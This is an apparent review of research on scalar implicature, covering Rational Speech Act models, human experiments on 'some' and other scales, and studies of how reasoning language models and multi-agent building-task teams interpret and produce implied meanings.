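The wonky-worlds model does well only when it assigns a higher utterance cost to "just the sandwich" than to "the sandwich and the soup". A strictly Bayesian version, in which the listener keeps her own prior and is uncertain only about the prior the speaker assumes, scored 561 even when the utterance costs were free parameters. In the last model, "the sandwich" has two readings, one literal and one meaning "only the sandwich", and the speaker uses it only if both readings are true or the difference between them doesn't matter to the question. A speaker who bought both items therefore has to mention the soup when someone asks for the whole order.

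### What the results mean for the grammatical theory

The best model includes the silent "only" of the grammatical theory, which Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector defended in 2012. Cremers and colleagues conclude that the grammar produces this reading without regard to probabilities, and that RSA-style reasoning then governs how people use and resolve the resulting ambiguity. Fox and Katzir had already argued that probabilistic theories are much less appealing as explanations of implicature if priors affect interpretation less than those theories predict.

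People in the experiment typed "just the sandwich" and similar answers about as often as "the sandwich", so they clearly had the option in mind. This counts against a possible Gricean objection that the listener never considers "just the sandwich" as an alternative. It also counts against leaving such messages out of the list of alternatives, as earlier RSA studies often did, even though this prevents the unwanted reading. There is therefore a good case for some mechanism besides informativeness and cost, but it is less certain that the mechanism must be grammatical. A convention that unmentioned items on a menu don't count would have the same effect here. The materials were also written, so participants could not hear whether Alex stressed "sandwich".

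The grammatical theory makes its most distinctive prediction for embedded cases. 27% of participants drew the embedded inference from the sentence about Verdi operas. This result is hard to explain with a theory that lets "only" attach inside a sentence, because so few people chose that reading, and also with a theory that rules it out, because some people did.

RSA in its basic form assigns meanings to whole sentences. Suppose two students each heard at least one opera, and it is equally likely that neither, one or both heard them all. The speaker can say "both heard some" or "both heard all". With alpha at 1, after "both heard some", L1 assigns a probability of 4/9 to neither having heard them all, 4/9 to one and 1/9 to both. L1 therefore treats it as unlikely that both heard all the operas, but it cannot favour "neither did" over "one did", because "both heard some" is the only available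 sentence that is true in either case.

Bergen and colleagues solve such problems by applying lexical uncertainty to the word "some" instead of the whole sentence. In the example, averaging over the three possible meanings of "some" now makes "neither heard them all" the most likely state, with probability 8/15, against 4/15 and 3/15 for the other two. The listener still reasons pragmatically, but about a reading that only a narrower "some" could produce.

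The prediction here also depends on the list of alternatives. If the speaker could also say "at least one of them heard all", plain RSA would give "neither" a probability of 0.63 without any uncertainty about word meanings. The embedded inference is therefore weak evidence for either side until researchers can establish independently which sentences listeners compare. Researchers also dispute whether some experiments measure embedded implicatures at all, or only a feeling that "some" fits certain pictures better than others.

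### Some scales, and some uses of "some", give weaker inferences

RSA treats "warm" and "hot" exactly like "some" and "all" if the priors, costs and alpha are the same, but people interpret the two pairs differently. *Scalar diversity* (van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2016) tested 43 pairs of words by asking, for instance, whether someone who hears Mary say that a film is good would conclude that she thinks it isn't excellent. The share of participants who drew the inference ranged from 4% to 100% across pairs (as reported by Aparicio and Ronai, 2024). Almost 90% inferred "not all" from "some", but fewer than 40% inferred "not excellent" from "good".

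The best predictor van Tiel and colleagues found was how distinct the two words are. People draw the inference more often when the words are far apart in meaning, and when the stronger word marks the end of the scale, as "all" does and "hot" does not. How readily the stronger word comes to mind made no difference in their data, although Hu, Levy and Schuster (2022) later found some evidence that it matters. Westera and Boleda (2020), in *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity*, used a finer measure of meaning and confirmed that people draw the inference less often when the words are more similar, but the effect was modest.

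A version of RSA can produce this pattern. In Carlsson and Dubhashi's structured RSA, the speaker gets partial credit when the listener infers a state similar to the true one, so a speaker who thinks a film is excellent loses little by calling it good. With two equally likely states and alpha set to 4, a listener who hears "good" believes "not excellent" with probability 0.69 if the states have a similarity of 0.9, and 0.92 if it is 0.1. The model was not designed for scales, and testing it would require an independent measure of similarity, since otherwise a suitable value could reproduce any rate.

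Context also affects the rates. Ronai and Xiang (2022) found that a supportive context and the word "only" raised the rates and reduced the differences between scales. Aparicio and Ronai (2025), in *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales*, found that rates vary even within a single pair of adjectives, depending on what the adjective describes and what the listener compares it with. For "some", *Lost ALL of your marbles?* (2015) cites a finding by Degen and Goodman that people infer "not all" more often when the context raises the question of whether Ann found all of the marbles than whether she found any. An RSA listener that tracks the question under discussion predicts this difference, as the school grant example showed.

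The test question inflates measured rates of scalar implicature. Asking whether a film described as "good" is "not excellent" makes participants think of the stronger word, and some people take "not excellent" to mean mediocre, which "good" does not imply. Geurts and Pouscoulous found that 62% inferred "not all" from "some" when asked about it directly, but only 34% rejected the same "some" sentence as a description of a picture in which "all" was true. A model's probability of 0.75 is therefore not a prediction that 75% of people will say yes in any particular task.

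Made-up sentences may also exaggerate how regular the inference is. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, took every use of "some" from a collection of recorded American telephone conversations. She set aside phrases like "some list", where "some but not all" makes no sense, and a few where "some" stood alone. For the remaining 1,363 uses, a total of 243 people rated from 1 to 7 how similar the original remark was to a version that said "some, but not all". A high rating means the speaker had already conveyed "not all".

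The average rating was 3.9 out of 7, too low for the inference from "some" to "not all" to be the normal case. Only 14.7% of ratings were at the top of the scale, and 19% were at the bottom. "I like some country music" scored 6.9, while "That would take some planning" scored 1.4. Some of the low scores may reflect how awkward the sentences sound with "but not all" added, since nobody says "some, but not all, planning". But raters agreed too much for the spread to be noise.

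Ratings were higher for "some of the" than for plain "some", for things the speakers had already mentioned, and when the phrase was the subject of the sentence. All three suggest a definite group that the listener can imagine the speaker covering completely. Together, these features explained about 14% of the variance, or 46% when differences between individual sentences and raters were included.

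Degen argues that listeners combine many such cues to estimate how likely the speaker is to mean "not all". This counts against theories that treat the inference as a default triggered by the word. It is less of a problem for RSA, which can represent context in its priors, questions and alternatives. But RSA doesn't specify their values, and a modeller who used the same values for every use of "some" would be wrong about a large share of its ordinary uses.

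### Slow inferences, children and differences between people

"Some elephants are mammals" is true if "some" has its literal meaning, "some and possibly all", and false if it means "some but not all". In *Some utterances are underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) used sentences like this to measure how long it takes to infer "not all". In their first experiment, people were slower and less accurate when they had to read "some" as "some but not all" than when they had to read it literally. People might simply be slower to say "false", so the second experiment changed the response keys to make both readings call for the same answer. The result was the same. In the third, participants were not told which reading to use, and those who chose "some but not all" took longest. In the fourth, people drew the inference less often when they had less time to answer.

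Bott and Noveck took this as evidence against the theory that listeners infer "not all" automatically and sometimes cancel it, since cancelling should take extra time. The result fits relevance theory, on which the inference itself takes extra effort. RSA doesn't predict response times, because it describes the belief a listener should reach, not the steps the brain takes to reach it. If its formulas did describe those steps, L1 would take longer than L0.

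Others dispute that the inference itself causes the delay. Van Tiel and Sun attribute it to the negation introduced in going from "some" to "not all", because people process negations slowly. If so, the inference from "not all" to "some" should take no extra time. *The Realization of Scalar Inferences* argues that these inferences are sensitive to context but require no extra processing effort. Degen and Tanenhaus (2014), in *Processing Scalar Implicature*, asked people to judge statements about how many of 13 gumballs had dropped from a machine. They proposed that listeners weigh several cues at once, so that speed depends on how well the context supports the inference. Huang and Snedeker (2018), in *Some inferences still take time*, defend the view that the inference is slow. The delay in Bott and Noveck's task is well established, but their sentences had no speaker and no purpose, which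 makes them a poor guide to conversation.

Children accept underinformative sentences more readily than adults. Ira Noveck found in 2001 that 8- to 10-year-olds accepted sentences like "Some giraffes have long necks" 89% of the time. They may not infer "not all" from "some". But when children as young as five have more than two answers to choose from, they stop giving such sentences the best mark, which suggests that many of them notice the sentence says too little but don't think it bad enough to call wrong. If so, children differ from adults in what they count as "true" and may have much the same beliefs about the speaker.

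Averages hide similar differences among adults. *Some Differences in Some* used judgments of sentences such as "Some oaks are trees" to sort people into those who consistently read "some" as "not all", those who consistently read it literally, and those who switched between sentences. Faster responders were more likely to be consistently literal, but personality traits and working memory didn't predict which group a person belonged to. So a group's average belief in "not all" could match the RSA value of 0.75 at alpha = 1 even if nobody in the group is near 0.75, because many people always draw the inference and a few never do.

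For reference games, Michael Franke and Judith Degen (2016) addressed this by allowing each person a different depth of reasoning. Their model predicted people's choices, especially listeners' choices, better than a model with a single depth for everyone. Listeners also adjust to the speaker. People who hear "the big" usually look first at an object that has a smaller counterpart nearby, because otherwise "big" would be unnecessary. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) describe evidence that this inference depends on how competently the speaker uses such words, and they studied what it takes to change the inference. In RSA terms, the listener learns a separate alpha for each speaker.

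People may differ in more than depth of recursion. Floyd and colleagues (2025) gave adults a large set of language tasks and found that their performance separated into three abilities: understanding social conventions such as indirect requests, interpreting intonation, and drawing causal inferences from knowledge of the world. A single number for how well someone reasons about speakers can't represent a person who is good at one of these abilities and poor at another.

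### Speakers who say more than they need

The RSA speaker adds a word only if it helps the listener enough to outweigh the penalty for using it. If the target is a small blue pin next to a big blue pin and a big red one, "the small pin" already identifies it, so "blue" adds no information. People often add the colour anyway, as in the furniture descriptions that Monroe and Potts used, but they add an unnecessary size much less often.

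Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *When Redundancy Is Useful*, replied by making literal meaning a matter of degree. A listener may misjudge whether a pin counts as small, but hardly ever whether it is blue. Say that a size word fits the right objects to degree 0.8 and the wrong ones to 0.2, and that a colour word fits to 0.99 and 0.01. The literal listener's probability for an object is then proportional to the product of these values:

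| Other pins | Shorter description | Longer description | Highest cost at which the extra word pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big blue, big red | "small": 0.67 | "small blue": 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Small red, big red | "blue": 0.98 | "small blue": 0.99 | 0.007 |

In the first row, the size alone would identify the target, but adding the colour makes the listener considerably more likely to choose correctly, because it rules out the red pin. In the second row, adding the size barely helps. If each extra word lowers the speaker's utility by 0.1, the speaker mentions the unnecessary colour and leaves out the unnecessary size, as people tend to do. Mentioning the colour is then rational, provided listeners really are less sure about sizes than about colours.

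Researchers disagree about whether listeners mind the extra words. Paul Engelhardt and colleagues concluded in 2006 that people notice when a description says too little but not when it says too much. Davies and Katsos (2013) attributed this to features of the experiments that encouraged redundant descriptions, and found that listeners are sensitive to both faults when those features are changed. Listeners can also draw conclusions from redundancy. People told that John went shopping and paid the cashier tend to infer that he doesn't usually pay, since that would explain why anyone mentioned it. As in the marbles example, an odd remark leads the listener to revise their idea of what is normal.

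People seem to infer implied meanings less reliably from too much information than from too little. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested SAGE in an experiment with 285 people, who chose the implied meaning less often when the speaker had said too much than when the speaker had said too little, said something irrelevant or used an unusual phrase.

### What matters for an agent that talks with people

Overreliance on the prior is the most dangerous problem for an agent, because people tend to say "some" about a routine event when it has gone wrong. Suppose all of a firm's backups succeed on 99% of nights, and some fail on the rest. A technician tells a monitoring agent, "Some of the backups finished." With alpha at 1, the plain RSA listener gives a failure a probability of only 0.02 and does nothing, whereas a person would go and check. Better statistics about its surroundings make an agent more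 prone to this error, so it needs to treat an odd remark as a reason to doubt its own expectations, as the wonky-worlds listener does.

Differences between scales matter nearly as much. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that a language model pushed uniformly towards pragmatic interpretation may infer too much where people infer little. An agent that drew equally strong inferences from every pair of words would conclude "not hot" from "warm" about as firmly as "not all" from "some".

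Redundant descriptions do little harm when the agent is the speaker. But a listening agent that expects no redundant words could take "the small blue pin" as a hint that there is another small pin, and start searching for it. Giving words graded meanings is a simple way to prevent this mistake.

People in a hurry draw the inference from "some" to "not all" less often, and some people consistently don't draw it at all. So whichever theory of the response-time delay is right, an agent that reports "some of the backups finished" to an engineer during an outage should add "but not all".

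## Language models as speakers and listeners

In Bott and Noveck's experiments, people inferred "not all" from "some" less often when they had less time to answer. By contrast, most language models that write out their reasoning before answering draw the inference less often the longer they reason. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, showed this by varying only how much a model reasoned, not its weights.

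### More reasoning, fewer implicatures

Kou and colleagues gave each model a sentence such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker thinks that some of the boys don't play. They counted "yes" as the pragmatic answer and "no" as the literal one. They also compared answers with and without written reasoning, using the built-in switch in models such as Qwen3 and an empty reasoning section in other open models. For GPT-5, they compared the highest and lowest effort settings.

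On 300 sentences with "some", the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave the pragmatic answer 38.8% of the time without reasoning and 1.1% of the time with it. With reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models in the study became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Read literally, "coffee or cake" allows both. Four models moved towards the pragmatic reading, five showed no significant change, and one shifted in only one answer format. The table shows the change in pragmatic answers, in percentage points, for four models. Its yes/no columns come from a smaller set of sentences than the 300 above.

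| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Pairs such as "good" and "excellent" | "Some", three-way question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | −38.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 | −5.1 |

The three-way question asks whether, if the speaker's sentence is true, "not all" must be true, must be false, or could be either. Kou and colleagues added it because a model that simply answers "yes" more often after reasoning will look more pragmatic. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" more often even when the researchers deleted the speaker's sentence, so part of the increase in its "yes" answers is unrelated to the word "some".

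The three-way question is also flawed, because it asks what must follow, and the strictly correct answer is that "not all" may be true or false. A model that shifts towards this answer may have become better at interpreting the question without any change in how it interprets what speakers mean.

A better check is to reword the original question so that "no" is the pragmatic answer. In that version, gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, also became more literal about "some", by 11.7 points. Qwen3 8B became more pragmatic, by 22.7 points from a starting rate near zero, so the wording of the question explains part of its large drop with the original wording. Many unrelated models shifted the same way, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size for any one model is much less certain.

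Results for newer models are more mixed. GPT-5.4 became 20 points more literal about "or" but hardly changed on "some". Qwen3.8 27B fell by only 13.7 points on the 300 "some" sentences, but this average combines large changes in opposite directions for different types of sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 became somewhat more pragmatic under both wordings of the yes/no question.

Reasoning improved Qwen3 8B's understanding of other kinds of nonliteral meaning. The model interpreted indirect answers correctly 17.5 points more often with reasoning, and it improved by 10.7 points on figurative language. In one example of an indirect answer, someone who is thinking of changing jobs is asked whether they want a new challenge, and replies that they have been bored at work. The difference from scalar implicature probably comes from the literal meaning. "Some" has a textbook definition in logic, so a model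 can check whether "not all" follows from it and find that it doesn't. The literal meaning of "I've been bored" doesn't answer the question, so more reasoning can only help by working out why the speaker mentioned it.

### Answers taken part-way through the reasoning

Kou and colleagues cut off a model's written reasoning at several points and made it answer at once, to find where its interpretation of "some" changes. Without any reasoning, Qwen3 8B gave the pragmatic answer 35.8% of the time in this test. That rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% after the complete reasoning. They call this pattern "entertain, then cancel".

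Not every model showed both parts of the pattern. Qwen3 32B had no early rise, and its rate was 17 points lower after 128 tokens and 57 points lower at the end. Skywork-OR1's rate dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed level.

The curves show how a model answers after reading part of its own reasoning. They don't show that its interpretation was "not all" at token 128 and changed later, because the answer is a response to interrupted reasoning, which is an unusual input, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that in 67.4% of Qwen3 8B's reasoning texts, at least one early cut produced a pragmatic answer and the final answer was literal. The average curves are better evidence than this figure, because Kou and colleagues made up to eight cuts in each text and the answers vary at random. If each of eight cuts had an independent 13% chance of producing a pragmatic answer,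 about two thirds of the texts would have at least one.

An experiment with the opening of the reasoning gives some support to the idea that its content matters, and not just its length. Kou and colleagues started the reasoning with one fixed sentence, which concerned either what the speaker intends to convey, careful step-by-step work, or what the words strictly entail. These are the rates of pragmatic answers for "some":

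| Condition | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 29.5% | 65.4% | 39.7% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Opening about careful steps | 2.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Opening about strict entailment | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Opening about the speaker's intention | 12.8% | 29.5% | 44.9% |

For the two larger models, the sentence about intention made a clear difference. For Qwen3 8B, its lead over the sentence about entailment was small enough to be noise.

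Kou and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which models become literal, by testing successive versions of the same model without reasoning. In the OLMo-3 family, the pragmatic rate fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of written reasoning. In the Tülu-3 family, it fell from 46.2% to 14.1% after training on preferences between answers. But in a version of Qwen2.5 that had learned from another model's written reasoning, it rose from 41.0% to 85.9%. The literal reading therefore depends on the training recipe, not on learning to reason as such.

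One of the study's smaller tests helps show whether models infer "not all" or follow a habit. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which, as in the story of Laura's letters, the speaker had checked either every case or only some. A panel of annotators reviewed 24 of them and judged "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every case, and acceptable otherwise. Most models hardly distinguished the two kinds of scenario. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B's rates differed by only 4.2 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose rates differed by 84 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort. For most of the models, then, the inference from "some" to "not all" behaves like a habit, which written reasoning can override but does not make sensitive to what the speaker has checked.

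### High scores without the speaker's sentence

A model with a habit of this kind can score very highly. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise an implicature and whether they drop it when the speaker takes it back. Its 46 scalar items come from recorded telephone calls. In one, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax", and the model has to judge the interpretation that some, but not all, places do. In a second version, the speaker cancels the implicature by adding, "I think they all do that now."

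Several models recognised every scalar implicature. The researchers then removed the speaker's sentence and asked the models whether the interpretation was true, based only on what they already knew. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still answered "true" for all 46 items. It is reasonable to guess that some but not all places charge high taxes, and the same is true of most statements of that form. In RSA terms, the prior for "some but not all" was already so high that hearing "some" could add nothing.

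The recognition test also contains no item for which the right answer is "false", so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. A perfect score could therefore come from inferring the implicature from the speaker's choice of words, from guessing based on world knowledge, or from a bias towards "true". The human score of 100% is hard to compare with the models' scores, because the researchers counted an item as recognised if people rated it above their own average, which included items in which the speaker had taken the implicature back.

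The cancellation test is harder to pass by default, because the model has to lower its probability for the interpretation once the speaker takes it back. With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3 8B's cancellation score on the scalar items rose from 82.6% to 95.7%, while its recognition score fell from 100% to 80.4%. When Kou and colleagues repeated the recognition test and let the model finish reasoning, the score fell to 65.2%. The higher cancellation score and the lower recognition scores both fit a more literal reading, since a listener who takes "some" to mean "at least one" has less trouble accepting "all".

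Implicatures from natural conversation were much harder. In one of these 50 items, a speaker says they live close to the golf course, which suggests they play there, but later takes this back by adding that the house is taking up their time. People recognised 78% of these implicatures, and the largest model of each family recognised between 42% and 60%. After the retraction, people lowered their ratings on 92% of the items, while GPT-5.4 lowered the probability it gave the implicature on 38% of them. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated that probability from ten sampled answers. If all ten were "false" before the retraction, the probability could not fall further, which probably explains part of the model's low score.

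How a model is asked matters as much for other scales. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) uses 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair. Cho measured a model's preference both by comparing the probabilities it gives to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good", and by asking it which conclusion it would draw.

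The two measures were only weakly correlated, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25, and some correlations were negative. Versions of Qwen2 almost never gave "not excellent" the higher probability, yet chose it nearly every time in some forms of the direct question. Neither result is convincing. Sentences with "not" may be less probable for reasons unrelated to implicature. In the direct question, the pragmatic conclusion was always option 1, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored perfectly.

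People draw the inference far less often for some word pairs than for others, so a perfect score is also the wrong target. A model that always concludes "not hot" from "warm" misunderstands most speakers. Cho found human-like gradual variation across pairs only in certain combinations of model and question. Her models were small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the lasting lesson is about how to test for the inference.

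### Three directors and a builder

*CRAFT* uses a building task to test whether a model can use language to get something done with a partner. A multiple-choice test about a sentence shows little about this ability. The target is a structure of coloured blocks on a three-by-three grid, up to three layers high. Three directors each see a different side of it, and a builder sees only the board and the directors' messages. Each turn, the builder may place a block, remove one or ask for clarification. Nobody sees the whole target, so each director has to work out what it alone can contribute.

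People can do this task, but it takes effort. In one recorded game, a director says "the long" and the builder touches a block and says it is yellow. The builder then asks about another block's colour, and removes a block only after a different director answers that the bottom one is green. A single action like this could take about 30 seconds and 23 turns of talk.

In the *CRAFT* experiments, 15 language models took the part of the directors, and GPT-4o-mini was always the builder. Each game lasted 20 turns and started from an empty board. The builder also received a list of up to five moves that would bring the board closer to the target, so that a poor result would reflect the directors' messages and not the builder's planning. Some of the results were:

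| Directors | Share of target completed | Share of turns spent removing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.2% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.3% | 54.0% |

The seven proprietary models made less progress on average than the eight smaller open ones, although another language model, acting as judge, rated the proprietary models' private reasoning and individual messages higher. The worst-performing teams removed blocks early, before there were many mistakes to correct. Three directors can each notice a different apparent error, and a builder who follows them in turn undoes its own work, which the researchers call a correction spiral. Across the 15 models, directors that made more use of what only they could see also asked for more removals, and teams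 that removed more blocks than necessary made less progress.

The list of good moves makes these results hard to interpret as a ranking of speakers. The structures had 23 blocks on average, so a builder that ignored its directors and took a listed move on each of the 20 turns would have finished most of the target, and probably more than any of the teams did. A director could therefore do well by sending messages too vague to distract the builder. The results still show that an accurate, well-phrased message can hurt the team if the other directors are asking for something else at the same time. RSA cannot represent this, because its speaker scores a message against one listener and ignores other speakers.

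### Usable instructions and the maxims

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, used the same building task to connect Grice's maxims with practical success. They state a theorem that an instruction is "fully actionable" if and only if it obeys all four maxims. The definitions compare three sets of statements:

- U is what the message literally entails.
- D is what follows from the director's own view of the target.
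- B is what is already true of the board.

A message is fully actionable if it meets two conditions:

1. Everything in U is also in D, and at least one statement in U is not in B.
2. The number of statements that U and D share, divided by the number that are in U or in D but not B, equals 1.

The same sets define the maxims. Quality requires everything in U to be in D. Relation requires U to contain something that is not in B. Quantity requires U to contain everything in D that is not yet in B, and nothing outside D. Manner requires the message to have a single reading.

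Condition 1 therefore restates the maxims of quality and relation. The fraction in condition 2 equals 1 exactly when U stays within D and covers everything the board still lacks, which is the definition of quantity. The theorem repeats the definitions for these three maxims, but it doesn't quite hold for manner. VanderHoeven and colleagues count every reading of an ambiguous message as part of U, so an ambiguous message whose readings are all true can meet both conditions. Their proof covers only ambiguous messages with at least one false reading.

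The definition of "fully actionable" also requires far more information than a builder needs to act. Suppose a director's wall still lacks nine blocks, and each block counts as one statement. "Put a small red block in the bottom left corner" supplies one of the nine statements, so the fraction is 1/9. The first message would have to describe all nine blocks to be fully actionable, but the builder can place only one block per turn, and this message fully specifies that move.

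Because U contains only what a message entails, the definition also excludes implicature. If a director says "two of the bottom blocks are red" and relies on the builder to conclude that the third is not, the fact about the third block counts as missing. A speaker who obeyed these versions of the maxims would never leave anything for the listener to infer, although Grice proposed the maxims to explain how listeners infer what speakers leave unsaid.

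The theorem suggests a testable prediction. False or irrelevant instructions should lead to moves that fail, for instance because a block has nothing to rest on. Ambiguous instructions, or ones with too much or too little information, should lead to moves that succeed but don't match the target.

### Full and divided information

VanderHoeven and colleagues first measured how well models do when nobody has private information. A single builder that saw all three sides and chose from a few correct moves at each step completed 92% of the target with GPT-4.1-mini and 93% with GPT-5.4-mini. Some games started with part of the structure in place, so the gain was about 63 percentage points. When three directors and a builder all saw all three sides but had to coordinate through messages, the gain was only 10 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 16 with GPT-5.4-mini.

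Much of this loss must come from having to communicate, since the teams had all the information they needed. But these builders also no longer had the list of correct moves, so the loss from communication is smaller than the comparison suggests.

The gain roughly halved again when the information was divided. The table shows the gain in percentage points after 20 turns, with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder. The researchers told the builder to take each message at face value, told it to ask whether each message was informative, true, relevant and clear, or gave it neither instruction. In half the conditions, the builder could also use a tool that estimated how far each director's instruction would advance the structure.

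| Instruction to the builder | GPT-4.1-mini directors, tool | GPT-4.1-mini directors, no tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

On a structure of 23 blocks, a gain of 5.8 points is little more than one extra block over 20 turns. Prompting for pragmatic listening made a significant difference only with GPT-4.1-mini directors and the tool, and that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05, with several comparisons). Without the tool, the prompt had no measurable effect. VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that GPT-5.4-mini writes messages that even a literal listener understands, which would explain why its builder gained nothing from the prompt. That would fit RSA, but each figure comes from 40 games and has a standard error of about 1.5 points,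 so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The tool helped in every condition. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe it as an approximation of what the pragmatic listener L1 should do, because it interprets each instruction separately and compares the results. But L1 compares what a speaker would have said in different states, which the tool doesn't do. The tool scores moves by progress towards a target the builder can't see. Any accurate score of this kind gives the builder information about the target, which probably accounts for part of the benefit.

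Preference training also improved the directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues recorded games between copies of GPT-4.1-mini and collected 6,201 pairs of messages from the same turn. In each pair, the preferred message was the one the builder had acted on, and the rejected message came from another director. After training on these pairs, open models described their walls more accurately, caused fewer failed moves and performed about as well as GPT-5.4-mini directors. The training rewards messages that one particular builder acted on, so the directors' language could drift, as it did in reward-trained speakers. Nobody has tested the trained directors with human builders.

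### Which failures did most harm

VanderHoeven and colleagues then examined which lapses by directors went with failed or incorrect moves:

- Quality: moves succeeded more often when directors described colour, size and layer accurately (p < 0.001). Accurate size mattered most. This makes sense, because a block of the wrong size may not fit, while one of the wrong colour always does.
- Relation: some directors kept giving instructions after their own wall was complete. Moves failed more often when the builder followed such an instruction than when it followed another director (p ≈ 0.007 for a GPT-5.4-mini builder and 0.031 for GPT-4.1-mini).
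- Quantity: longer messages from untrained directors went with more failures and less accurate moves when GPT-4.1-mini was the builder. A GPT-5.4-mini builder showed no clear effect.
- Manner: two instructions in one message made no significant difference (p ≈ 0.19).

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the maxims in this order, from most to least harmful, and argue that the order confirms the theorem's division. The ranking is shaky because it compares levels of statistical significance, which depend on how many cases of each kind occurred as well as how much harm each did. Two of the measures are also weak, since word count is a crude measure of saying more than necessary and two clear instructions in one message aren't really ambiguous. The evidence on quality and relation is more solid. It matters in practice because a better listener can make sense of a long or untidy message but can't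 recover facts that the speaker got wrong.

When the directors' descriptions were inaccurate in the quality test, a better listener (GPT-5.4-mini as the builder) found a legal move more often, but these moves were no more likely to be correct. Monitoring only failed moves would not have revealed this.

### Training models to consider what else a speaker could have said

*PragReST* trains a model on its own answers to compare what a speaker said with what they would otherwise have said. This raised scores on tests of implied meaning by about 5 points. In Park and colleagues' error analysis, answers that missed what the speaker was trying to do fell from 40 to 22, and answers that stopped at the literal meaning fell from 30 to 15, but inferences unsupported by the context were no rarer. A listener can think of an alternative sentence without knowing whether the speaker had a reason to use it.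 Language models had the same difficulty judging alternatives for SAGE.

Training on the same principle also produced average gains of 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.7 points for gpt-oss, two other families of models. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same. The reward came from the model's own judgement of whether an answer was correct, and the method worked even though that judgement disagreed with people on 20 of 100 examples.

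A model can match human accuracy on general tests of implied meaning and still usually take "some" literally in sentences like "some of the backups finished." Kou and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model from *PragReST* on their own sentences. With ordinary reasoning, it gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the Qwen3 model it started from, but Qwen3 reached 29.5% on the same sentences without reasoning or extra training.

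Kou and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. For questions about what someone who says "some" or "or" believes, they used the answer the model gives after its first 128 tokens of reasoning. On new sentences this raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5%, and that of a related DeepSeek model from 2.2% to 8.1%. Accuracy on literal questions stayed the same, but only because the method is not applied to them. The method also needs a rule that identifies in advance which questions to apply it to, which a model in an ordinary conversation would not have.

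### Whether people understand the message

Reference games don't require deciding which reading of a message is correct, because a message succeeds if the listener identifies what the speaker meant. But success depends on who is listening. In the party game with clues on a scale from 0 to 100, the clues that Qwen3 32B chose by RSA worked better than human clues when the same model guessed, although people understood human clues best. The evidence from the building teams has the same weakness, because every listener was a language model, often the same one as the speaker.

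Written reasoning had a different effect in this game than it had on "some". It made Qwen3 32B's clues slightly easier for people, but scoring 32 candidate clues against a model of the listener helped nearly three times as much. Combining the two was barely better than scoring alone.
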